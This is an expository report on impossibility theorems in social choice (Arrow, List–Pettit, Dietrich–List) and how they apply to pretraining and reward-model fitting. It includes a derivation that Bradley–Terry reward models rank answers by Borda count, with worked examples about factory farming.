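# Limits on combining preferences in reward models and limits on combining moral judgments in pretraining

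## Two kinds of opinion and two stages of training

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's views into one collective view. Its older branch deals with preferences, such as voters' rankings of candidates, which a voting rule turns into a single result. A younger branch, judgment aggregation, deals with claims that people accept or reject, as when several judges each decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. Researchers in both branches have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no rule can have certain desirable properties at the same time.

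The theory has a new application in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers build them from the views of many people. A model first learns from text in which authors assert things, and later from people who compare answers and pick the better one. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from 2026, the training data include public text from the internet, other datasets and synthetic text from other models, and the company also engages crowd workers for "preference selection".

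### Pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Developers take a large body of text, have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the model so that the token the author actually wrote becomes more probable. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the quantity to minimise is

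$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

The penalty for the author's next token is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true or who wrote it. If some authors continue "factory farming is" with "wrong" and others with "necessary", the model gets the lowest average penalty by spreading its probability over both. This report later covers how closely that spread follows the vote ratio, which is the share of authors who accept a given sentence.

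Pretraining text comes from an enormous number of authors. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of text at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens, with a trillion tokens taking up three to five terabytes. Laboratories gather 10 to 20 times more than they use and filter the rest out. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that the collections are often so large that the people training on them cannot be sure what they contain. The "electorate" of pretraining is therefore whoever wrote text that a crawler found and a filter kept, and nobody designed it as a sample of humanity.

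A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

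### Reward learning from human feedback

The further training is called post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is one part of it. The method exists because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes an answer good. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers so that it learns to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

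In a comparison, an annotator sees a prompt and two answers, and picks one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and almost everyone would pick it over the other, which vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

The reward model turns many such choices into a single score for each answer. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

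$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. In practice, the scores come from a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, so the model can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

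Fitting a reward model looks like measurement when the question is the colour of the sky, but it is harder to see it that way when the question is morally contested. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about factory farming and 60 choose answer A. The best-fitting reward for A is then higher than the reward for the other answer by log(60/40), or about 0.4. The difference is the same whether all 100 people are undecided, each with a 60% chance of choosing A on a given day, or 60 firmly hold one moral view and 40 firmly hold the opposite one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people really do disagree, fitting a reward model also aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that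 way.

The last step can exaggerate the majority's preference. Developers train the language model to maximise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In an idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is its score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the two answers above are the only ones possible and start out equally probable, the model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, which matches the annotators' split, and about 98% of the time when β is 10.

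Current practice is more complicated than the textbook account above. Developers now use preference training alongside other methods, notably reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert also notes that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI systems. Some developers have a model judge answers against a written constitution, but Halpern and colleagues observe that writing the constitution still requires combining people's preferences, now over principles instead of answers.

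### Preferences, judgments and degrees of belief

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of a set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the standard requirements. The person must be able to compare any two options, and the ranking must be transitive, meaning that if the person finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z.

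Judgments concern propositions. The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, that people are to judge, and a person's judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that the person accepts. The formal theory requires this set to be complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains whatever on the agenda follows from the rest). Rejecting a proposition means accepting its negation, so someone who stays silent on a proposition has not rejected it. Most people whose words end up in training data have never written about factory farming, for example, so completeness is a considerable idealisation when the "voters" are people who write web pages.

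A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is in a proposition. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) distinguish credences from judgments, in which a person either accepts a proposition or does not. Anyone who accepts two propositions must accept their conjunction, but someone who is 70% confident of each, and regards them as independent, should be only 49% confident that both are true.

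An annotator's choice reveals part of a preference ordering. An author who writes "factory farming is wrong" expresses a judgment. The pretrained model instead outputs a probability for the next token. This probability resembles a degree of belief, but it is a prediction about text, so a 70% chance that the next word is "wrong" does not mean 70% confidence that factory farming is wrong.

According to List and Pettit, the two aggregation problems differ mainly in how the issues are connected. Combining preferences means ranking the alternatives on an issue that people treat as separate from other issues, while combining judgments means settling several issues at once, where the answers to some constrain the answers to others. An aggregation rule is a function that takes everyone's orderings or judgment sets and returns a collective ordering or judgment set. Majority voting is the obvious candidate,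 but it can fail for both problems.

### The Condorcet cycle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to buy factory-farmed meat. Answer A condemns it outright. Answer B sets out the arguments on each side. Answer C declines to take up the moral question and talks about nutrition. Three annotators rank the answers:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
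| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

None of the annotators is unreasonable. Annotator 3, for example, wants chatbots to avoid ethics, but prefers a plain verdict to a survey of opinions if a chatbot must answer.

Majority voting on each pair produces a cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is transitive. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

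A reward model's scores can't reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Given these three annotators and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the model gives all three answers the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle in the data. This is consistent with a general result that, under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, meaning by how often, on average, people prefer each answer to the others.

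Cycles can arise beyond this example, though they may not be common. When three people each strictly rank three options, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. Real opinions are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the actual rate of cycles could be much lower or higher.

### The discursive dilemma

The corresponding problem with judgments became known through courts. In the standard case, which List and Pettit take from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager wrote about the paradox in 1986, and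 *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

The same pattern turns up in moral argument. Take three propositions:

- P: causing suffering for mere pleasure is wrong.
- Q: factory farming causes suffering for mere pleasure.
- R: factory farming is wrong.

Suppose everyone agrees that R holds exactly if P and Q both do. Three authors judge as follows:

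| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Author 2 accepts the moral principle but thinks that factory farming feeds people, which is more than mere pleasure. Author 3 accepts the description of factory farming but rejects the principle, perhaps because this author thinks animal suffering has no moral weight. Each author's position is consistent, but the majority's position is inconsistent, because most authors accept each premise, all agree that the premises settle the matter, and most deny the conclusion.

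The contradiction requires only half of the agreement, that P and Q together are enough for R. It therefore remains even though R could hold without P and Q, since people have other grounds for opposing factory farming, such as pollution or the risk of disease.

List and Pettit also give a starker case, in which three employees unanimously reject a pay sacrifice although a majority accepts each of the three premises in its favour. The paradox arises because different people make up the majority for each premise. Only Author 1 belongs to both the majority for P and the majority for Q.

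A group in this position must give something up. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which here is that factory farming is wrong. It can keep its majority verdict on R and overrule its majority on P or Q. Or it can let the majority decide every proposition and accept the contradiction. List and Pettit call this a dilemma between responsiveness to the individual members and collective rationality, the requirement that the collective output be complete and consistent (for preferences, complete and transitive).

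Preferences between answers don't show the structure that causes these problems. If Authors 2 and 3 were annotators comparing an answer that condemns factory farming with one that defends it, both might well pick the defence. One disputes a description and the other a moral principle, but the comparison would record the same choice for both.

### Two questions

Impossibility theorems rule out many alternatives to majority voting as ways of avoiding both failures. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem applies to preference orderings over three or more options, while List and Pettit's 2002 theorem and its successors apply to judgments on connected propositions. List and Pettit compared the two theorems and found that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other, so a limit on combining preferences does not automatically apply to judgments.

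For language models, this raises the question of which family of theorems limits which stage of training. Applying Arrow's theorem to reward models looks reasonable, since scores at least induce a ranking. Applying the judgment theorems to pretraining needs an argument, because a pretrained model outputs probabilities and not a judgment set. Another question is whether one can accept what both families imply about how to combine people's views.

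## Arrow's theorem and the judgment-aggregation theorems compared

Majority voting works well when a group chooses between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, weighs all voters equally, treats both options alike and ensures that an extra vote for an option never harms it and always breaks a tie in its favor. As List and Pettit point out, a decision can differ from May's case in two ways. The group may have to rank three or more options, which makes Condorcet cycles possible, or judge several connected propositions, which makes discursive dilemmas possible. In both cases, many rules other than majority voting also run into difficulties.

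### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns a group of two or more people who each rank at least three options, with ties allowed. No aggregation rule that always produces a complete and transitive collective ordering meets all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual orderings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
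- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Independence is the least obvious of the four, and the Borda count shows what it rules out. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two people rank B above C above A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 7 points and A gets 6. If the two people then move C from second place to last, A gets 8 points and B still has 7. The group now ranks A above B, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

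### List and Pettit's theorem

The 2002 theorem of List and Pettit applies to any agenda that contains two logically unrelated propositions P and Q, their conjunction "P and Q", and the negations of all three. The factory-farming example has the same structure, because everyone there agrees that R holds exactly if P and Q both do. No aggregation rule produces complete, consistent and deductively closed collective judgment sets while meeting three conditions:

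- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgment sets.
- Anonymity: swapping people's judgment sets among them makes no difference to the result.
- Systematicity: the collective view on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. In a group of three, one person might accept both P and Q, one only P, and one only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness commits it to "not P", "not Q" and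 "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts P and Q and one who rejects both. For even groups, they construct a tie between "P and Q" and its negation.

Neither theorem is stronger than the other. List and Pettit's theorem requires anonymity and systematicity, which are stronger conditions than Arrow's non-dictatorship and independence, respectively. But it has no Pareto condition, so it also covers rules that can overrule a unanimous group.

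In *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, Mongin (2012) argues that systematicity has only technical advantages, because it forbids a group to consider a proposition's content. A court, for example, might reasonably want more support for "the defendant is liable" than for "there was a contract". Independence allows this, so an impossibility theorem that assumed independence instead of systematicity would be more troubling. Such a theorem exists, but it applies only to agendas with tighter logical connections.

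### How tightly an agenda is connected

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) uses two measures of how propositions constrain each other. Both rely on minimally inconsistent sets, which are sets of propositions that can't all be true together but become consistent if any one is removed. For example, P, Q and "not both P and Q" form such a set.

An agenda is minimally connected if it meets two requirements:

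- It contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions.
- It contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members.

The agenda with P, Q and "P and Q" qualifies. The set "P", "Q" and "not both" is inconsistent, but negating the first two members gives "not P", "not Q" and "not both", which are consistent.

Both requirements exclude agendas on which the impossibility is easy to avoid. For example, if every minimally inconsistent set has only two members, majority voting by an odd number of people is always consistent. Any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to accept both propositions in an inconsistent pair.

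The requirement about even numbers excludes a stranger case, the agenda with a, b and "a if and only if b", where the last proposition means only that a and b are both true or both false. Anyone with consistent views accepts an odd number of these propositions, either one or all three. Suppose three such people vote, and the group accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it. Their acceptances add up to an odd total, so the group also accepts an odd number of propositions, which makes its judgments consistent. This parity rule satisfies systematicity and has no dictator, but it is absurd because a proposition passes with one supporter and fails with two.

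Path-connectedness is a more demanding property. One proposition conditionally entails another if it implies the other when combined with further propositions on the agenda. These further propositions must be consistent with the first proposition, and also with the negation of the second, so that they don't imply the second on their own. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other one, leaving aside propositions that are true or false by logic alone.

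Rankings of A, B and C provide an example. Here is a chain from "A is better than B" to the opposite claim:

1. "A is better than B" implies "A is better than C", given "B is better than C".
2. "A is better than C" implies "B is better than C", given "B is better than A".
3. "B is better than C" implies "B is better than A", given "C is better than A".

The second helper contradicts the starting claim, so nobody could consistently accept that claim and all of these helpers together. The chain matters because each link ties how the group treats one proposition to how it treats the next.

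Dietrich and List call an agenda strongly connected if it is both minimally connected and path-connected. Their main theorem is that, for a strongly connected agenda, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and the unanimity principle. The unanimity principle requires the group to accept any proposition that everyone accepts. A companion theorem replaces independence with systematicity, and it requires only minimal connectedness and no unanimity principle. The only rules that satisfy its conditions either copy one person's judgments or always accept the opposite of what one person accepts.

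Mongin credits Dokow and Holzman with proving the converse of the main theorem: if an agenda lacks either property and the group has at least three members, some non-dictatorial rule meets all the conditions.

### An agenda with a way out

The agenda with P, Q and "P and Q" is minimally connected but not path-connected. P leads to "not Q", given "not both P and Q", but no chain leads back from a negated proposition to an unnegated one, because none of the relevant minimally inconsistent sets contains two negations.

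Mongin describes a rule that exploits this gap. The group accepts each of P, Q and "P and Q" only if everyone does, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always consistent, because the group accepts the conjunction exactly when it accepts both parts. If everyone accepts both P and Q, then everyone also accepts "P and Q", so the group accepts all three. If someone rejects P or Q, that person also rejects "P and Q", so the group rejects the conjunction and at least one of its parts.

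The rule satisfies independence, since the group's view on P depends only on people's views on P. It respects unanimity, and it has no dictator, since any member can block P but nobody can get it accepted alone. It fails systematicity, though, because the same two supporters can be enough for one proposition and not for another. If Authors 1 and 2 accept P and Author 3 does not, the group rejects P, but if Authors 1 and 2 accept "not P" and Author 3 does not, the group accepts "not P".

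The rule gives a consistent but bleak result in the factory-farming example. Author 3 blocks the principle that causing suffering for mere pleasure is wrong, Author 2 blocks the claim that factory farming causes such suffering, and the group denies all three propositions.

Even this way out works only if people don't vote on the link between the propositions. Suppose they also vote on L, the claim that R holds if and only if P and Q both do. One author accepts P and Q but rejects R and L. Another rejects P, Q and R but accepts L. Every proposition now has an opponent, so under the unanimity rule the group rejects all four. But L is true in the logician's sense when P and R are both false, so the group has contradicted itself. Mongin shows that adding the link makes the agenda path-connected. "Not P" implies R, given "not L", and R implies P, given L. The theorem then applies, and no other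 independent rule can replace the unanimity rule without breaking one of the remaining conditions.

The same thing happens with rankings. Suppose a group starts from the default ranking A, B, C and reverses a pair only if every member ranks it the other way. One annotator ranks the answers B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. Both put C above A, so the group does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the group keeps the default order of A above B and B above C, which creates a cycle. Since the agenda of ranking propositions is path-connected, changing the default can't solve the problem in general.

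Arrow's theorem applies to preferences whenever there are enough options for a Condorcet cycle, but an agenda of judgments can allow a discursive dilemma without forcing every independent, unanimity-respecting rule to be dictatorial. Dietrich and List (2005) observe in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* that most of the standard examples in the literature are of this kind.

The same paper shows how limited the additional freedom is. A rule is unbiased if it treats each proposition in the same way as its negation, though it may treat different issues differently. If a minimally connected agenda can't be split into two logically unrelated parts, any unbiased rule on it that respects unanimity and always gives complete and consistent results is a dictatorship. A non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions therefore has to treat some proposition differently from its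 negation, as the unanimity rule does by tilting towards "no".

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) extends this work to agendas on which every proposition contains "necessarily" or "possibly", using the same condition under another name. Nagai and Ono find that repeating "necessarily" in front of a single proposition can create enough connections to force a dictatorship. Their proof relies on a special circular arrangement of possible worlds, so the result may not apply to "must" and "may" in ordinary moral talk.

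### Arrow's theorem as a result about judgments

Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their own theorem. They do this by translating preferences into judgments:

1. For every pair of distinct options x and y, put the proposition "x is better than y" on the agenda, together with its negation.
2. Add the rules for rankings to the logic itself. If x is better than y, then y is not better than x, and x is also better than anything that y is better than. Of any two options, one is better.
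3. Match each ranking with a judgment set. Someone who ranks A above B above C accepts "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C", and rejects the three reverse claims.
4. Check that the agenda is strongly connected.
5. Apply the theorem. Its conditions, read as conditions on rankings, are Arrow's.

Transitivity becomes a logical constraint in the second step. Three options form three pairs, so there are eight ways to say which option in each pair is better. Six are rankings and the other two are cycles. The cycles are now contradictions in the same sense as accepting P and Q while denying "P and Q".

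The minimally inconsistent set for the check in the fourth step is the cycle "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Negating the first two claims gives the consistent ranking C, B, A, so the agenda is minimally connected. Chains like the one above make the agenda path-connected.

The correspondence between the two frameworks is as follows:

| Preference aggregation | Judgment aggregation |
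|---|---|
| Preference ordering over the options | Judgment set on the agenda of ranking propositions |
| Three or more options | Strongly connected agenda |
| Rules for rankings, including transitivity | Consistency and completeness |
| Universal domain: all combinations of orderings | Universal domain: all combinations of judgment sets |
| Collective rationality: a complete and transitive ordering | Collective rationality: a complete and consistent judgment set |
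| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Independence |
| Weak Pareto principle | Unanimity principle |
| Arrow's dictator | Dictator over judgments |
| Arrow's theorem | Corollary of the theorem for strongly connected agendas |

A Condorcet cycle is then a special case of the discursive dilemma. Majorities accept "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", even though everyone accepts that "better than" is transitive.

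If ties are possible, translating preferences into judgments makes the independence and unanimity conditions stronger than Arrow's, so Dietrich and List obtain a slightly weaker theorem. Mongin reports that Dokow and Holzman later recovered Arrow's full theorem, including ties. The translation also captures only the order of the options, so it cannot represent a score that measures how much better one answer is than another. It also translates a preference into a belief about which option is better, which is open to dispute.

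### Why a dictator appears

The proof for strongly connected agendas is based on winning coalitions. A coalition wins for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly the members of that coalition do. Rankings of A, B and C are enough to illustrate the argument.

Given path-connectedness, independence and unanimity imply systematicity, meaning that the same coalitions win for every proposition. Suppose coalition G wins for "A is better than B". Let the members of G rank the options A, B, C and let everyone else rank them B, C, A. The group puts A above B because G wins, and B above C because everyone does. By transitivity it puts A above C. Only the members of G rank A above C, so by independence G also wins for "A is better than C". Repeating this step along the chains extends the result to every other proposition.

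The group must accept either "A is better than B" or "B is better than A", but not both, so a coalition wins exactly when the people outside it lose. The whole group wins by unanimity, so the empty coalition loses.

Enlarging a winning coalition can't make it lose. Suppose a coalition G wins but a larger coalition H containing it loses, so the people outside H win. Suppose also that the members of G rank the options B, C, A, the other members of H rank them C, B, A, and the people outside H rank them C, A, B. The group puts B above C because G wins, A above B because the people outside H win, and C above A because everyone does. These rankings form a cycle, so H must win.

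The decisive step is that if two coalitions win, the people who belong to both also win. Let G and H be winning coalitions, and give people these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both G and H | A | B | C |
| Members of H only | C | A | B |
| Everyone outside H | B | C | A |

This is the pattern of the Condorcet cycle, with coalitions in place of single annotators. All the members of H, and no one else, put A above B, so the group does too. All the members of G, and perhaps some others, put B above C, and so does the group. Transitivity then requires the group to put A above C. The only people who put A above C are those in both coalitions, so the group's ranking of A and C follows theirs.

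Repeating this step shows that the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves, so there is at least one such person. That person is a dictator, because the group accepts whatever that person accepts. Otherwise, the people who reject it would form a winning coalition without that person.

For general judgment agendas, the proof uses minimally inconsistent sets instead of cycles. The step about overlapping coalitions relies on the set with at least three members, and the step about larger coalitions relies on the even-number requirement.

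### Why the translation doesn't run backwards

If judgments were also a special case of preferences, Arrow's original framework would cover both, but it is hard to say what the options would be. They can't be single propositions, because options must exclude each other and someone can accept both P and Q.

Whole judgment sets do exclude each other, so List and Pettit consider treating each set as an option. But a person's judgments then reveal only a first choice. Author 2 accepts the principle about suffering and rejects the description of factory farming, but these judgments don't show which other position Author 2 would find least bad. One could assume that people prefer positions that differ from their own on fewer propositions, but this adds information that the judgments don't contain. Dietrich and List add that treating a judgment set as a single option loses the logical structure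 inside it. Their 2007 paper left open whether a useful reverse translation exists.

List and Pettit also show that even if people do rank whole positions, either paradox can occur without the other. In the following examples, adapted to factory farming, "yes–no" means accepting P and rejecting Q. The verdict on R follows from the two answers.

| | A dilemma without a cycle | A cycle without a dilemma |
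|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes–yes, no–yes, yes–no, no–no | no–no, yes–no, no–yes, yes–yes |
| Author 2 | yes–no, no–yes, yes–yes, no–no | no–yes, no–no, yes–no, yes–yes |
| Author 3 | no–yes, yes–yes, yes–no, no–no | yes–no, no–yes, no–no, yes–yes |

The authors' favourite positions in the left-hand column are those of the original discursive dilemma, where majorities accept P and Q but a majority rejects R. There is still no cycle, because "no–yes" beats every other position in a majority vote. This position accepts that factory farming causes suffering for mere pleasure but denies that this would make it wrong.

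In the right-hand column, the majority preferences form a cycle: majorities prefer "no–no" to "yes–no", "yes–no" to "no–yes", and "no–yes" to "no–no". But if the authors vote on the propositions according to their favourite positions, majorities reject P and Q and everyone rejects R, so the collective judgments are consistent.

### What the theorems have in common

Despite these differences, List and Pettit trace both paradoxes to the same loss of information. If a rule satisfies independence and anonymity, the group's view on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept or reject it. In the factory-farming example, P and Q each have two supporters and one opponent, and R has one supporter and two opponents. The same totals would result from three inconsistent authors, two who accept P and Q but reject R and one who does the reverse.

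The rule treats the two situations identically. It also can't distinguish the three rational annotators behind a Condorcet cycle from three people with cyclical preferences, two of whose cycles run in one direction and one in the other. The mathematician Donald Saari concluded from the case of preferences that independence is a bad requirement, since a rule that ignores whether its input is rational can't guarantee a rational output. List and Pettit mention another reading, in which the conditions are reasonable and the loss of information explains why the paradoxes occur. Saari's reading seems more useful for designing a rule, because it shows what information to put back.

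### Escape routes

Each condition in the theorems suggests a way to avoid the impossibility by giving that condition up. It would be simpler to treat people's judgments as noisy measurements of a single truth and average out the noise. But List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, point out that people may agree to disagree, particularly about normative propositions, so statistical pooling is not enough. List and Pettit set out the main alternatives for preferences and judgments:

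| What to relax | For preferences | For judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority voting, if the rankings are similar enough in structure | Majority voting, if the judgment sets are similar enough in structure |
| Non-dictatorship or anonymity | Let one person decide | Let one person decide |
| Independence or systematicity | Borda count | Decide the premises first and derive the rest |
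| Collective rationality | Rank one option above another only if everyone does | Accept only what everyone accepts and leave the rest open |

Majority voting gives consistent rankings if, for example, the options lie on a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. For judgments, the corresponding condition is that the people can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every proposition, so its judgments are consistent because that person's are. The three authors in the factory-farming example cannot be lined up this way, because each of them disagrees with the other two on one of the three propositions. Whoever stands in the middle therefore separates two people who agree on that proposition.

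A group that gives up completeness can use a less demanding rule than unanimity. If there are k propositions, not counting their negations separately, the group can accept whatever more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than one person in k then rejects any given accepted proposition, so at least one person accepts them all, and they can't contradict each other. For P, Q and "P and Q", the threshold is two thirds. But the group may not accept everything that follows from the propositions it accepts. If 70% accept P, 70% accept Q and 40% accept both, the group accepts P and Q but takes no position on their conjunction.

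The remedies differ most on independence. For preferences, List and Pettit name the Borda count, which satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. To compare two options, it also uses people's rankings of the remaining ones, which independence excludes. For judgments, they suggest voting on the premises and deriving the rest, which would commit the factory-farming group to R. The premises must be logically unrelated, or the majority judgments on them could contradict each other.

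This remedy restores the logical connections between propositions, but it ignores people's votes on the conclusion. It also requires agreement on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit note that there is no independent way to identify them. Someone who is more certain that factory farming is acceptable than of any general principle about suffering would treat that verdict as the premise and reject a principle that conflicts with it.

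## How a reward model combines annotators' preferences

The usual way of fitting a reward model avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that the training objective can amount to a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

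### From the training loss to Borda count

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between answers a and b in which annotators choose a, so that $p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1$. Let $r(a)$ be the score of a, and write $\sigma$ for the logistic function, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$. Fitting the model means minimising

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

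The penalty has the same logarithmic form as in pretraining.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that there are so many comparisons that chance doesn't affect the result, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

If one raises the score of a single answer a slightly, the loss changes at the rate

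$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{b \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - p(a,b)\Big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The right-hand side adds up how often answer a wins against each of the other answers, which is its Borda count up to a constant factor. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that total. The fitted scores therefore predict each answer's total correctly, but they can be wrong about every individual comparison.

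A short argument shows that the scores put the answers in Borda order. Adding ½, which is $\sigma(0)$, to both sides makes the left-hand side $S(r(a))$, where $S(x) = \sum_c \sigma(x - r(c))$ and the sum runs over all the answers, including a. S is the same for every answer and increases with x, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this by contradiction and mention that Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014 without considering disagreement among annotators.

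The loss has no minimum if, for example, one answer wins all its comparisons. A higher score for that answer always fits the data slightly better, so the score grows without limit. The usual fix is to add a small penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$. This adds $\lambda r(a)$ to the left-hand side of the condition. The added term also increases with the score, so the ranking still follows Borda count.

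### Five annotators and three answers

The five people who illustrated Borda count earlier can serve as annotators. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by three votes to two, and all five prefer B to C. Since only differences between scores matter, one can set the score of A to 0. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The resulting predictions are as follows:

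| | Annotators' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's two shares add up to the same total in both columns: 120% for A, 140% for B and 40% for C. B comes first because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of answers, to illustrate a counterintuitive result. A majority puts A first, so A wins every pairwise vote and is the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences also contain no cycle that could explain the result. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes between whether some set of scores can reproduce the majority's ranking and whether the Bradley–Terry model fits the vote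 shares. Any scores with A above B above C would reproduce the majority's ranking here, but fitting the model doesn't produce such scores, because the fit depends on the size of each majority as well as its direction.

Further training can then turn B's small lead into a large one. If the three answers start out equally likely, the earlier formula with $e^{\beta r}$ gives B a probability of 51%, A 38% and C 11% when β is 1. When β is 10, the model answers B about 95% of the time, even though three of the five annotators preferred A.

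Removing C from the data leaves only the 60–40 split between A and B, so A gets the higher score even though no annotator has changed their mind. With β at 10, the model now gives answer A about 98% of the time, as in the earlier example with two answers.

In this example, all five annotators rank C directly below B, so C could just be a badly worded version of B. Adding a bad paraphrase of an answer to the data can thus lift that answer above another that most people prefer to it. Language models write many near-copies of the same answer, so developers could easily collect comparisons with this structure by accident.

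### How the scores coexist with Arrow's theorem

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) was an early paper to apply Arrow's theorem directly to reward learning, along with a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about individual rights. A reward model takes in any collection of rankings and returns a complete and transitive one, so it must fail at least one of Arrow's other conditions.

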